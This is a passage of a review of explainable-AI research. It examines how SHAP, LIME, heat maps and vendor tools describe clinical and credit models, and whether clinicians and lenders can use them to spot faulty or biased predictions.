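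Khalid and colleagues also had a language model turn the SHAP values into short written reports, which they showed to 12 cardiologists. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 12 runs from 61.5% to 99.8%. The cardiologists were not asked to find errors, and the two reports printed in the paper both explain correct predictions, so the survey can't show whether their trust would have fallen if the model had been wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they measured perceptions, not the effect on diagnosis.

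In one of those reports, the language model also named a specific diagnosis, premature ventricular contraction, although the prediction was only "anomaly". A cardiologist who found this convincing was partly agreeing with the language model's medical knowledge.

Clinicians can rate an explanation highly even when it is misleading. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians rated explanations of a heart-disease model from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). Overview plots of SHAP values scored 4.5 and LIME scored 3.1. Statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" scored 4.2, and one clinician said, "I can tell the patient what to change". But such a statement describes the model's estimate, not the effect of treatment.

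Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and nurses about three explanations of one patient's estimated risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked SHAP first, and ten said it agreed with their own reasoning. Two senior cardiologists had already checked the case and the explanations for plausibility, which is reasonable in a study that compares formats but makes the agreement weak evidence about the model.

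The interviewers also asked what each explanation conveyed about the accuracy or reliability of the prediction. Nine of the 15 responded favourably about SHAP. Yet a SHAP plot can look just as orderly when the prediction is badly wrong as when it is correct.

### A believable explanation of a doubtful prediction

Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, trained models on data from 233 patients to identify whose diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery. Five clinicians from one institution rated the SHAP explanations of the best model, a neural network. Their highest average rating, 4.60 out of 5, was for how well the feature ranking fitted clinical experience.

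The ranking matched doctors' expectations partly because some inputs overlapped with the outcome. The study defined remission as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) below 6.5% at least three months after the patient stopped all glucose-lowering drugs. The inputs included current HbA1c and whether the patient still took diabetes tablets. Doctors would expect both to be related to remission, but neither helps predict it before the operation.

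The researchers point out this overlap themselves. When they removed the inputs closely tied to the outcome, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.760. The best model restricted to preoperative information reached 0.707. Among the clinicians, two found one of the plots hard to read, one worried that colleagues would mistake SHAP values for clinical effects, and two wanted to see trends over time. None of their reported criticisms concerned the overlap.

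In the paper's example of an individual explanation, the model gave a patient a 24% chance of being in remission, below its baseline of 38.5%. The main reasons were eating one meal and four snacks a day, a weight of 67 kg and a 24% weight regain. The paper also mentions "persisting hyperglycemia", with an HbA1c of 5.5%. But 5.5% is a normal reading, and the patient took no diabetes tablets. Unless they were on insulin or had only recently stopped treatment, they met the study's definition of remission, so the 24% estimate looks badly wrong.

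The plot may have been reversed. About 63% of the patients were in remission, so a baseline of 38.5% is oddly low and much closer to the 37% who were not. If the output was the chance of *not* being in remission, the prediction makes sense, but the effect of every feature was given in the wrong direction. Eating one meal a day would then have counted in the patient's favour. This is only a guess, but either way the written interpretation sounds convincing, because poor diet and weight regain are believable reasons for diabetes to persist.

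### Selecting for plausibility

A plausible SHAP ranking is still some evidence that a model is sound, but it is weaker evidence if researchers searched for such a ranking. Suppose 40 of 100 candidate models have a serious fault. Doctors find the ranking plausible for 54 of the 60 sound models and for 24 of the 40 faulty ones, since many faults work through ordinary clinical measurements. If a hospital keeps only the models with plausible rankings, 24 of the remaining 78 are faulty, so the check reduces the share of faulty models from 40% to 31%.

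Now suppose the researchers try three explanation methods on each model and report the one that looks best. If each method has the same chance of looking plausible, independently of the others, a faulty model gets at least one plausible explanation with probability

$$1 - 0.4^3 \approx 0.94$$

Nearly all the sound models pass too, so about 37 of the 97 models that pass (38%) are faulty. The check now achieves almost nothing. Real methods are not independent, so the check would lose less of its value, but it would still lose some.

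Researchers can also adjust the model until its feature ranking looks right. If they delete an odd feature and retrain, the model may pass a review it would have failed before, even though it still has the same fault, as in the wheezing example.

### Checks that do not depend on agreement

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) describes a way to test whether a feature's importance is justified. The task was to predict which of 199 fragments of mutated tumour protein provoke an immune response. Such predictions help in designing personalised cancer vaccines. The inputs included the gene each fragment came from and the type of HLA, the molecule that displays fragments to immune cells.

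The gene's name received 69% to 82% of the total SHAP value in five of the twelve model types, including logistic regression and a neural network. In the six tree-based types, it received less than 4%, and HLA ranked first. A biologist could probably find a reason for either ranking.

Retraining the models gave clearer evidence. Without the gene, their average balanced accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.719 to 0.714. When González also removed HLA, it fell to 0.629, and every kind of model got worse.

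The gene's name had such high SHAP values because there were 173 genes for 199 fragments, so the name was almost enough to identify each fragment. A model that gives each gene its own weight can use those weights to memorise individual fragments. The SHAP values correctly showed that the gene's name strongly affected the output, but relying on it was little help in predicting new fragments.

For the shuffled-label control, González randomly reassigned the gene names among the fragments, retrained the model and recalculated the SHAP values, repeating this five times. The shuffled names can't contain any information about immunity. The result is a ratio:

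$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of SHAP value with real labels}}{\text{average share with shuffled labels}}$$

| Feature | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Logistic regression | 1.00 |
| Gene | Neural network | 1.01 |
| Gene | Linear discriminant analysis | 1.04 |
| Gene | Support vector machine | 1.45 |
| HLA | Six tree-based models | 2.31 to 4.30 |

A ratio near 1 means a meaningless column would have looked just as important. González draws no conclusion from the 1.45, because the shuffled runs for that model varied implausibly little. Permutation importance also shuffles a column, but it does not retrain the model, so it can't show how important a meaningless column would have looked after training.

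The control can also miss features that matter. In linear discriminant analysis, which had the highest balanced accuracy, no feature clearly outperformed its shuffled version, not even HLA. But removing HLA from that model, which already excluded the gene, lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. A feature with a ratio near 1 may therefore still be useful, which is a reason to check by retraining the model without it.

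Lenders and hospitals both have data columns, such as an applicant's employer or a patient's referring doctor, where many values appear only a few times. The surgical studies rarely compared features with randomly shuffled copies. Dong and colleagues list Boruta, a method that makes this comparison, among the techniques the field underuses.

A shuffled-label control would not have detected the asthma problem, because the pattern in the records was real. The control can show whether a pattern is more than noise, but not whether it will hold when treatment changes.

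A related problem is that a ranking usually comes with no indication of its uncertainty. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) say that no method existed for putting confidence intervals around the average absolute SHAP value, and they provide one in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. The difficulty is that positive and negative errors don't cancel out when absolute values are averaged. Suppose a feature has no effect, but estimation errors give it +0.02 for half the patients and −0.02 for the other half. Its average is zero, but its average absolute value is 0.02, so it appears to matter.

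Their method corrects for errors in the estimated model and replaces the sharp corner of the absolute value at zero with a smooth curve, so that standard statistical theory applies. The resulting interval describes the relationship between features and outcomes in the population, not one particular fitted model. It could help a researcher judge whether blood pressure matters more than cholesterol, but a validator could not use it to check which features the hospital's own model relies on. The method also assumes that mixing one person's features with another's produces combinations that could occur, which is false if, for example, the mixing produces a male patient recorded as pregnant.

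A simpler way to check the stability of a ranking is to recalculate it on resampled data. Algeffari and colleagues did this 200 times, and the same five features ranked highest in 70% of the samples. Their random forest shared four of its top five features with the neural network. This suggests that the fifth feature deserves less attention than the first. But weight regain ranked first in both models, and the researchers had measured it at the same time as remission. Resampling the same patients can't reveal a problem with when or how the data were recorded.

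A computer can also test some explanations directly. Mozolewski and colleagues generated altered heart tracings to show what would have changed a model's diagnosis. Three cardiology experts gave positive feedback on the readability and clarity of the displays, but such feedback can't show whether the altered tracings change the model's diagnosis. The researchers tested this by running the tracings through the model. The diagnosis changed in 98.9% of cases for heart attacks, but in only 13.2% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

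### Transfusion advice with and without reasons

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Hur and colleagues measured how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each of six patient vignettes, they made a decision before and after seeing an AI system's advice.

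The advice came as the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, or the result with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. The researchers counterbalanced the design so that differences between the vignettes would not favour any one form of advice.

They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice:

$$W = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

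A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a surgeon plans to have 6 units of blood ready, sees advice to prepare 2, and settles on 3, the score is (3 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 0.75. The score is undefined if the person's first answer already matches the advice.

| Average score | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
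| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Clinicians moved halfway towards the advice when they saw only the result, and almost three quarters of the way when they also saw the SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. The clinical explanation increased acceptance about as much as the SHAP plot had. No version included the clinical explanation without the plot, so the experiment can't show whether the plot still contributed anything once clinicians had reasons in medical language.

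Nor could the design tell good acceptance from bad. The formula for the weight of advice has no term for the right answer, and the other three measures are ratings. Suppose a surgeon first plans 6 units, the advice is 2, and the surgeon moves by the average amount for each form of advice:

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final plan | 4.0 units | 3.6 units | 3.1 units |
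| Error if the patient needs 2 units | 2.0 too many | 1.6 too many | 1.1 too many |
| Error if the patient needs 6 units | 2.0 too few | 2.4 too few | 2.9 too few |

The same explanations improve the plan when the advice is right and make it worse when the advice is wrong. A useful explanation would lead clinicians to give more weight to good advice and less to bad advice, but an average over all cases can't show whether this happened. For example, Haas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which radiologists with heat maps made more accurate diagnoses overall but overruled the system less often when it was wrong.

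The clinical explanation was more persuasive, which is useful in practice but also a reason for caution. Someone who knows medicine can usually write good reasons for a recommendation, whether or not the model used them. If the model recommended little blood because of a recording error, a fluent paragraph about the patient's healthy blood count could hide the error better than the SHAP plot would.

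To tell whether clinicians are right to accept the advice, researchers could include some they know to be faulty, as others have done with biased diagnostic models. They could also compare the clinicians' final decisions with how much blood real patients later received. That comparison would be imperfect, because the amount depends on the surgeon's habits as well as the patient's needs.

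## Commercial explanation tools tested on credit models

Hur and colleagues measured how far clinicians followed advice that came with a SHAP plot, but not whether the plot described the model correctly. US lenders need correct descriptions because their refusal notices must name factors that their systems actually scored. Several companies sell software that finds those factors in a black-box model. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested seven companies' tools on the same credit models. Stanford's business school collaborated on the project with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre in Washington. FinRegLab (2022) announced the first edition in April, and the updated edition followed in July 2023.

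### The models and the vendors

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The models predict which applicants will fall seriously behind on any card, go bankrupt or have a card debt written off within two years. The researchers had no outcome for about 250,000 applicants, mainly because lenders had refused them. About 15% of the rest defaulted.

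| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

The boosted trees had a larger lead over the logistic regression than complex models had on the home-equity data. But this isn't a fair test of interpretable models, because the simple models had far fewer features and the researchers spent less time choosing and preparing those features by hand than a lender would.

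The seven vendors were Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran free versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The vendors applied their own tools and submitted the answers, so the results may be better than a lender's staff would get. The researchers gave the vendors aliases that change from one part of the study to the next, so a lender can't use the study to choose a product.

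Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures paid for the work. Mastercard and JPMorgan would benefit if regulators accepted complex credit models, but the findings are mixed enough that the funding doesn't seem to have determined the results.

### Do the named features explain the refusal?

The researchers picked 3,000 applicants whose default risk the boosted trees put above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five vendors' tools and four free versions each produced a list of four features per applicant as the reasons for refusal. Six of the nine sets of reasons came from SHAP and three from LIME.

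Nobody knows in advance which explanations of a real lender's model are correct, so Blattner and colleagues devised two indirect tests. The neighbour test looks for an applicant who closely resembles the refused one on the four named features. If the model would approve that neighbour, something other than those four features must have mattered. The perturbation test improves each named feature, usually by one standard deviation, and records how much the estimated risk falls. For comparison, the researchers also ran both tests on four features chosen at random.

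| | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in risk, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random features | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the tools that picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values did well on both tests, while LIME did little better than chance. Vendors' tools were no better overall than the free ones that used the same method.

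Two of the SHAP tools ranked features by absolute value, ignoring the sign, and this made a large difference. The complex models would have approved 15% to 24% of these tools' neighbours. Suppose an applicant's SHAP values are +9 for card utilisation, +6 for missed payments, +4 for recent inquiries, +2 for account age and −12 for a long-standing mortgage. A tool that ignores the sign puts the mortgage first among the reasons for refusal, although it counted in the applicant's favour. Analysts often rank features across a whole model by absolute value, so a lender could easily do the same in refusal notices.

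LIME's strong result on the logistic regression calls for some caution. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME did well because it approximates the model with a straight line, which suits a logistic regression. The perturbation test may also favour the wrong features. Suppose that in a linear model, a one-standard-deviation increase in utilisation adds 10 points of risk, and the same increase in inquiries adds 3. An applicant has average utilisation, but their inquiries are three standard deviations above average.

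| | Utilisation | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution compared with the average applicant | 0 | **9** |
| Fall in risk after improving it by one standard deviation | **10** | 3 |

SHAP and the CFPB's method of comparing the applicant with all applicants both give credit inquiries as the reason. A tool that named credit utilisation would still score better on the perturbation test, because that test measures which feature would change the decision most, rather than which feature set this applicant apart.

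The neighbour test has the opposite weakness. A tool can score well on it by naming a feature the model doesn't use, if that feature is closely correlated with ones it does use, as body mass index was in the health example. The perturbation test would expose this error, since changing an unused feature has no effect. A lender should therefore want a tool that passes both tests. For the logistic regression, the researchers could also have calculated each feature's exact contribution from the coefficients and compared the tools' explanations with those values, which would have been a stronger test than either.

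### Four features out of 652

Even with the best tools, improving only the four features they identified brought at most 15% of refused applicants under the 10% cut-off in the complex models. This was partly because some applicants started far above the cut-off and partly because features are correlated. If a credit file records this month's card balance, the average balance over a year and the highest balance over two years, a perturbation that lowers only the first leaves the other two as evidence of heavy borrowing. In the neighbour test, a person with a low balance this month usually has low values on the other two as well, so the four features appear to explain much more.

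The tools that used positive SHAP values could at least be used to distinguish a feature from others closely correlated with it. The researchers replaced each named feature with the one most correlated with it and ran the perturbation test again. For these tools, changing the original features always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the substitutes did. For LIME, this was true only 56% of the time.

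The vendors also tried to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, though US law does not require lenders to suggest such changes. They suggested an average of eight changes for the logistic regression, and these worked for 80% of applicants. For the boosted trees, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which worked for 36%. One tool reached 98% on the boosted trees, but only by changing about 235 features per applicant. A quarter of the changes suggested for the boosted trees were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year in real files.

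The suggested changes typically shared only one feature with the four reasons for refusal. A lender that wants to give applicants useful advice therefore needs to calculate suggested changes separately from the reasons for refusal.

The study did not produce an actual notice. A lender has to translate model features into phrases such as "too many recent inquiries", but the credit bureau had required the researchers to hide some of the feature names from the vendors. Even if a tool identified the right four features, the lender's wording could fail to convey their meaning, particularly if it has to fit hundreds of features into a few standard phrases.

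### When tools disagree

Two tools can describe the same refusal differently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of the top k features that appear on both lists:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Suppose tool A lists utilisation, late payments, inquiries and account age, in that order. Tool B lists late payments, utilisation, card balance and inquiries. They share three of four features, so their agreement is 75%. A stricter measure counts a feature only if it has the same position on both lists, which gives 0% here. Another version requires the two tools to agree on whether the feature raised or lowered the risk.

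*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) named the problem and proposed ways to measure how much explanations disagree. Of the data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Practitioners often resolved them with improvised rules of thumb.

Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four features each pair of tools shared. They then sorted the features into 14 kinds, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, and counted again.

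| Average number shared, out of 4 | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools using positive SHAP values | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| LIME tools | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |
| All pairs of tools | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |

So an applicant refused credit based on a complex model could get two or more different reasons depending on which tool the lender bought, even if both tools are good. This doesn't necessarily break the rules, since the CFPB's commentary allows more than one method.

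Counting related features as the same removed only about a fifth of the disagreement among the good tools, although Blattner and colleagues conclude that it removed most of it. For example, a complex model may have separate features for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may pick different ones. In the table, the good tools differed on an average of 2.21 features out of four before grouping and 1.75 afterwards. The LIME tools gained more from grouping, but their original choices were close to random.

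The researchers also tried four groups based on the type of loan. The good tools shared 3.10 features on average, but all pairs of tools, including the poor ones, shared 3.51. With groups that broad, agreement between tools is almost useless for judging their quality.

Correlations are better evidence for their view. In the complex models, the features that two good tools put in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs and 0.13 for the LIME tools. The good tools seem to pick up related information, even when they label it differently. A lender could add up the SHAP values of related features before choosing the top four, as it could add up related points on a scorecard. Blattner and colleagues think grouping features is promising but did not test it.

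The reasons also change with the model. When tools using positive SHAP values explained the boosted trees and the larger neural network for the same applicants, only about 1.2 of the four features matched on average. This is less worrying, because the two models may really have used different features.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), written partly by Arthur employees, proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. A lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Testing each tool against the model, as Blattner and colleagues did, seems a better way to choose a tool.

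### Finding the sources of a racial gap

Lenders also use these tools to find out why a model approves applicants from some groups less often. Since July 2026, a gap in approval rates has not counted as discrimination in itself under Regulation B, but it still can under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws.

The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, then compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants. Their main measure was the minority approval rate divided by the white approval rate. At a 20% risk cut-off, the boosted trees approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.72. Many lenders look for a ratio of at least 0.8.

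Each tool listed the ten features that contributed most to the gap. To check a feature such as past bankruptcies, the researchers sampled more white applicants until bankruptcies were equally common in both groups, then ran the model again. If bankruptcies contributed much to the gap, the ratio should move towards 1.

Tools that combined a feature's importance in the model with its correlation with race nearly always beat random features, and equalising one of the features they identified raised the ratio by an average of 0.17. Tools that did not use importance in the model beat random features just 19% of the time and raised the ratio by only 0.06. One of these looked for the features that best predicted an applicant's race, whether or not the credit model relied on them.

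This test changes much more than the named feature, because people with fewer bankruptcies usually have better records in other ways. With a 10% cut-off, changing the ten named features alone improved the ratio for only 4% of the answers on the boosted trees and 14% on the larger neural network. A fair-lending reviewer should therefore read "bankruptcies" as a label for a group of related facts about a borrower.

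Two vendors recommended deleting the worst features and retraining the model. For the boosted trees, this either left the gap unchanged or reduced it but made the model much less accurate. The retrained model probably relied on correlated features instead, since there are many among the 652. Deleting asthma from the pneumonia model failed for the same reason.

Methods that searched automatically for a fairer model did much better. Most of them trained the model to reduce the gap and the prediction error at the same time. On the boosted trees, these methods raised the approval ratio by about 0.10 while the AUC fell by about 0.025. The fairest versions approved 10 to 20 percentage points more minority applicants, but also approved more people who later defaulted. These methods did not require knowing which features had caused the gap, so in this case the explanation was accurate but of little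 use for fixing it.

Blattner and colleagues also tested whether the tools could identify which features drive each model overall, which a bank's validator would want to know. Again, the features that some tools identified reliably outperformed random and closely correlated features, while those from other tools did not. The successful tools could also identify why a model's predictions changed on data from a later period.

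### How people misread the charts

A tool that passes these tests is faithful, but its output won't necessarily help a validator find more faults in a model. Readers can misinterpret a correct chart, and nobody in the study used the lists to look for errors in a model.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP charts and InterpretML's additive-model plots to look for common problems in a model. Many of these specialists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) cites this study as evidence that data scientists widely misuse these tools, then examines how such mistakes arise in people without technical training.

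They reused the home-equity data, presenting it as applications for a higher credit-card limit. A neural network scored each applicant from six features. Nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning looked at three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP chart, the smallest changes that would produce a better score, and curves of how the score would change as each feature varied.

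The participants read each chart correctly but rarely noticed when it couldn't answer a question. Four of the nine assumed that a SHAP value also shows whether to raise or lower a feature. One reasoned that because three features had counted against the applicant, their values must be low and "we need to increase them".

A feature's SHAP value doesn't show whether increasing that feature would improve or worsen a person's score. Suppose a credit model gives its best scores to people with about four loans. Someone with one loan and someone with eight could both have a SHAP value of −5 for their number of loans, but another loan would help the first person and hurt the second.

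All nine also treated the feature with the steepest curve as the most important. This confuses what would change the score with what produced it, as in the linear example with utilisation and inquiries.

Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these beliefs. One participant ranked the features from the curves, saw a similar ranking on the SHAP chart, and took the match as proof that the curves show importance. A validator who checks one explanation method against another could make the same mistake if the two methods measure different things but happen to give similar results.

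### A chatbot that corrects the reader

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot to correct such misreadings. A language model identifies the user's question and uses written notes on each method's limits to check whether the chart on the screen can answer it. If the chart can't, the chatbot says why and then shows an explanation that can. Ordinary software calculates the explanations, so the language model doesn't invent the numbers.

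An online study with 316 people tested the chatbot. Some saw only a SHAP chart or a set of curves with a short description. Others could also ask a limited chatbot that pointed out what the chart couldn't show, and the rest used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. The right answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

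| Correct answers | Chart only | Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Six of the ten questions were unanswerable, so someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, which is better than people did with either chart alone. When the chatbot was added to the SHAP chart, accuracy on the four answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. The published figures imply that accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from about 37% to 73%. Because people improved on the answerable questions too, the chatbot did more than make them doubtful.

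People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask it at least ten questions, so some of their improvement may come from the extra practice. Practice can't explain why the full chatbot helped more than the limited one, since those two groups took about the same time.

The simplest step for a bank would be to print a warning on each SHAP chart that it doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed. The limited chatbot is the closest test of this idea. It tailored its warnings to each person's questions, but produced less than half the improvement of the full chatbot. Bank staff might need fewer warnings than the participants, most of whom knew little about AI or how lenders set credit limits. But staff would also have a harder task, because they would have to judge whether a score was wrong, while the participants only had to understand the scores.

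## Clinicians shown a biased model, with and without explanations

The people who tested Xuan and colleagues' chatbot only had to understand a score, but a doctor using a diagnostic model also has to notice when it is wrong. The FDA's independent-review criterion is based on the assumption that doctors can do this if they see the basis of a recommendation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They deliberately biased the model's advice and showed about half of the clinicians heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected the model's output.

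### Three biased models

The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they took an online survey about nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways) was a cause.

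According to The Hospitalist, clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI advice, to measure their baseline accuracy. For the next six, they saw a model's estimates for the three diagnoses, and for the last, they saw advice from a hypothetical colleague. Accuracy was the share of all their separate diagnostic judgements that were correct.

For three of the six patients with AI advice, the estimates came from a standard model. For the other three, they came from a model with one built-in fault. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the faults:

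| Diagnosis | When the biased model always gave a high likelihood |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or higher |
| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a particular image filter |

Each clinician encountered only one of these faults and saw standard estimates for the other two diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's advice with heat maps and 231 to see the advice without them.

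University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two of the heat maps. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map highlights a clinically relevant part of the lung. For a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's map highlights bones and other areas outside the lungs, because the researchers had trained that model to predict age, and low bone density is a sign of age. They then presented its output as a likelihood of pneumonia, and some clinicians diagnosed the patient with it.

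A map showing that a pneumonia model relies on the spine is medically implausible but, as far as anyone can tell, faithful to the model. A doctor who sees it has a good reason to ignore the model.

### How much accuracy the clinicians lost

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
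| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than standard advice raised it. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This is consistent with the study's design, in which every bias made the model report a disease too often.

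With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have had no effect, or they may have recovered as much as 7 of the 11 lost points. They did not recover the full loss, because clinicians who saw them were still clearly below their baseline. The study also provides little evidence that heat maps help with the standard model, since the 1.5-point difference between seeing and not seeing them is small compared with the uncertainty in each result.

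These figures also show how a model can raise average accuracy while harming one group. Suppose a share q of a hospital's cases falls in the group for which the model is biased. If good advice gains g points and biased advice loses l, the model makes no difference on average when

$$(1-q)\,g = q\,l \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

That gives 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, without heat maps and 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%, with them. If 15% of a hospital's patients are over 80, its average accuracy would rise by about 2.4 points when it uses the pneumonia model with heat maps. An administrator would probably call this a success, even though accuracy for patients over 80 had fallen by 9 points.

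### Why the strange heat maps didn't put clinicians off

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the maps to be obvious and were surprised that clinicians still relied on the biased models. In the university's account, she says that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A clinician has to know what the colours mean, notice that they are in the wrong place, conclude that the estimate is unreliable, and then make the diagnosis as if they had never seen it. The map also shows where the model found its evidence but not what it found there, so a clinician who sees a coloured spine can't tell from the map that the model is estimating age.

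The participants were generalists, not radiologists, and the entry criteria did not require experience with AI. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the maps better. Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that more research was needed on how to train clinicians to recognise the limits of AI.

The online format is another limitation. Doctors on a ward can re-examine the patient or ask a colleague, and a patient's life may depend on their answer. But they have less time to study a heat map than someone filling in a survey at home, so it isn't clear which way the online setting biased the result. The sample was also young, with a median age of 34.

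AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, describes several habits of mind that could lead clinicians to miss an AI system's errors. One is complacency, which grows when a system is rarely wrong. Complacency can't explain much here, because each clinician saw only six sets of estimates and half were biased, but it would be a bigger problem in a hospital. Another is that clinicians find it hard to think past an obvious answer once the model has suggested it, which fits the loss of specificity better.

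A single odd heat map is also easy to dismiss as a quirk. Someone who looked through 200 of the pneumonia model's maps would see the same bones highlighted repeatedly, always in old patients, but each clinician given heat maps saw only three from a biased model.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Even a specialist with plenty of time might not find the fault in a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added artefacts to images and trained models that verifiably relied on them (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They then measured whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know what the artefact was.

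The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution includes heat maps. Concept activation measures how strongly a model responds to an idea the user defines, such as "rib" or "text label". Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. None worked reliably when the artefact was unknown, and they did especially badly when it was not visible as an object, as with a blurred background.

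Concept activation doesn't let users test for an idea that hasn't occurred to them. Heat maps can highlight part of an image, but they can't isolate a blur or filter that affects all of it. The biased COPD model relied on this kind of change, so even an expert might have learned nothing useful from its heat maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which attribution methods indicated that a model depended on an artefact it didn't use. A reviewer who trusts the attribution map could reject a sound model or retrain it unnecessarily.

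*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies in its subtitle that some post hoc explanations may be effective at finding unknown spurious correlations, and it offers a way to score every type of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, because explanations of a faulty model may differ measurably from those of a sound one without a person noticing. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed differences that were meant to be obvious.

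### Neurosurgeons with a truthful heat map

A heat map could fail because it misdescribes the model. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* that they reduced this risk by comparing how truthfully 16 common methods explained the model and picking SmoothGrad, which averages the heat maps from many slightly noisy copies of an image.

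*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each judged the grade of a glioma, a type of brain tumour, on 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, then 87.7% with the prediction of a model that was 88.0% accurate, and finally 88.5% with the heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

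The surgeons made 875 judgements in each condition, so 0.8 percentage points is about seven more correct answers. According to the review, 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong. If each change turned a wrong answer into the right one or the reverse, a net gain of seven means the surgeons changed about 18 answers and got five or six of them wrong.

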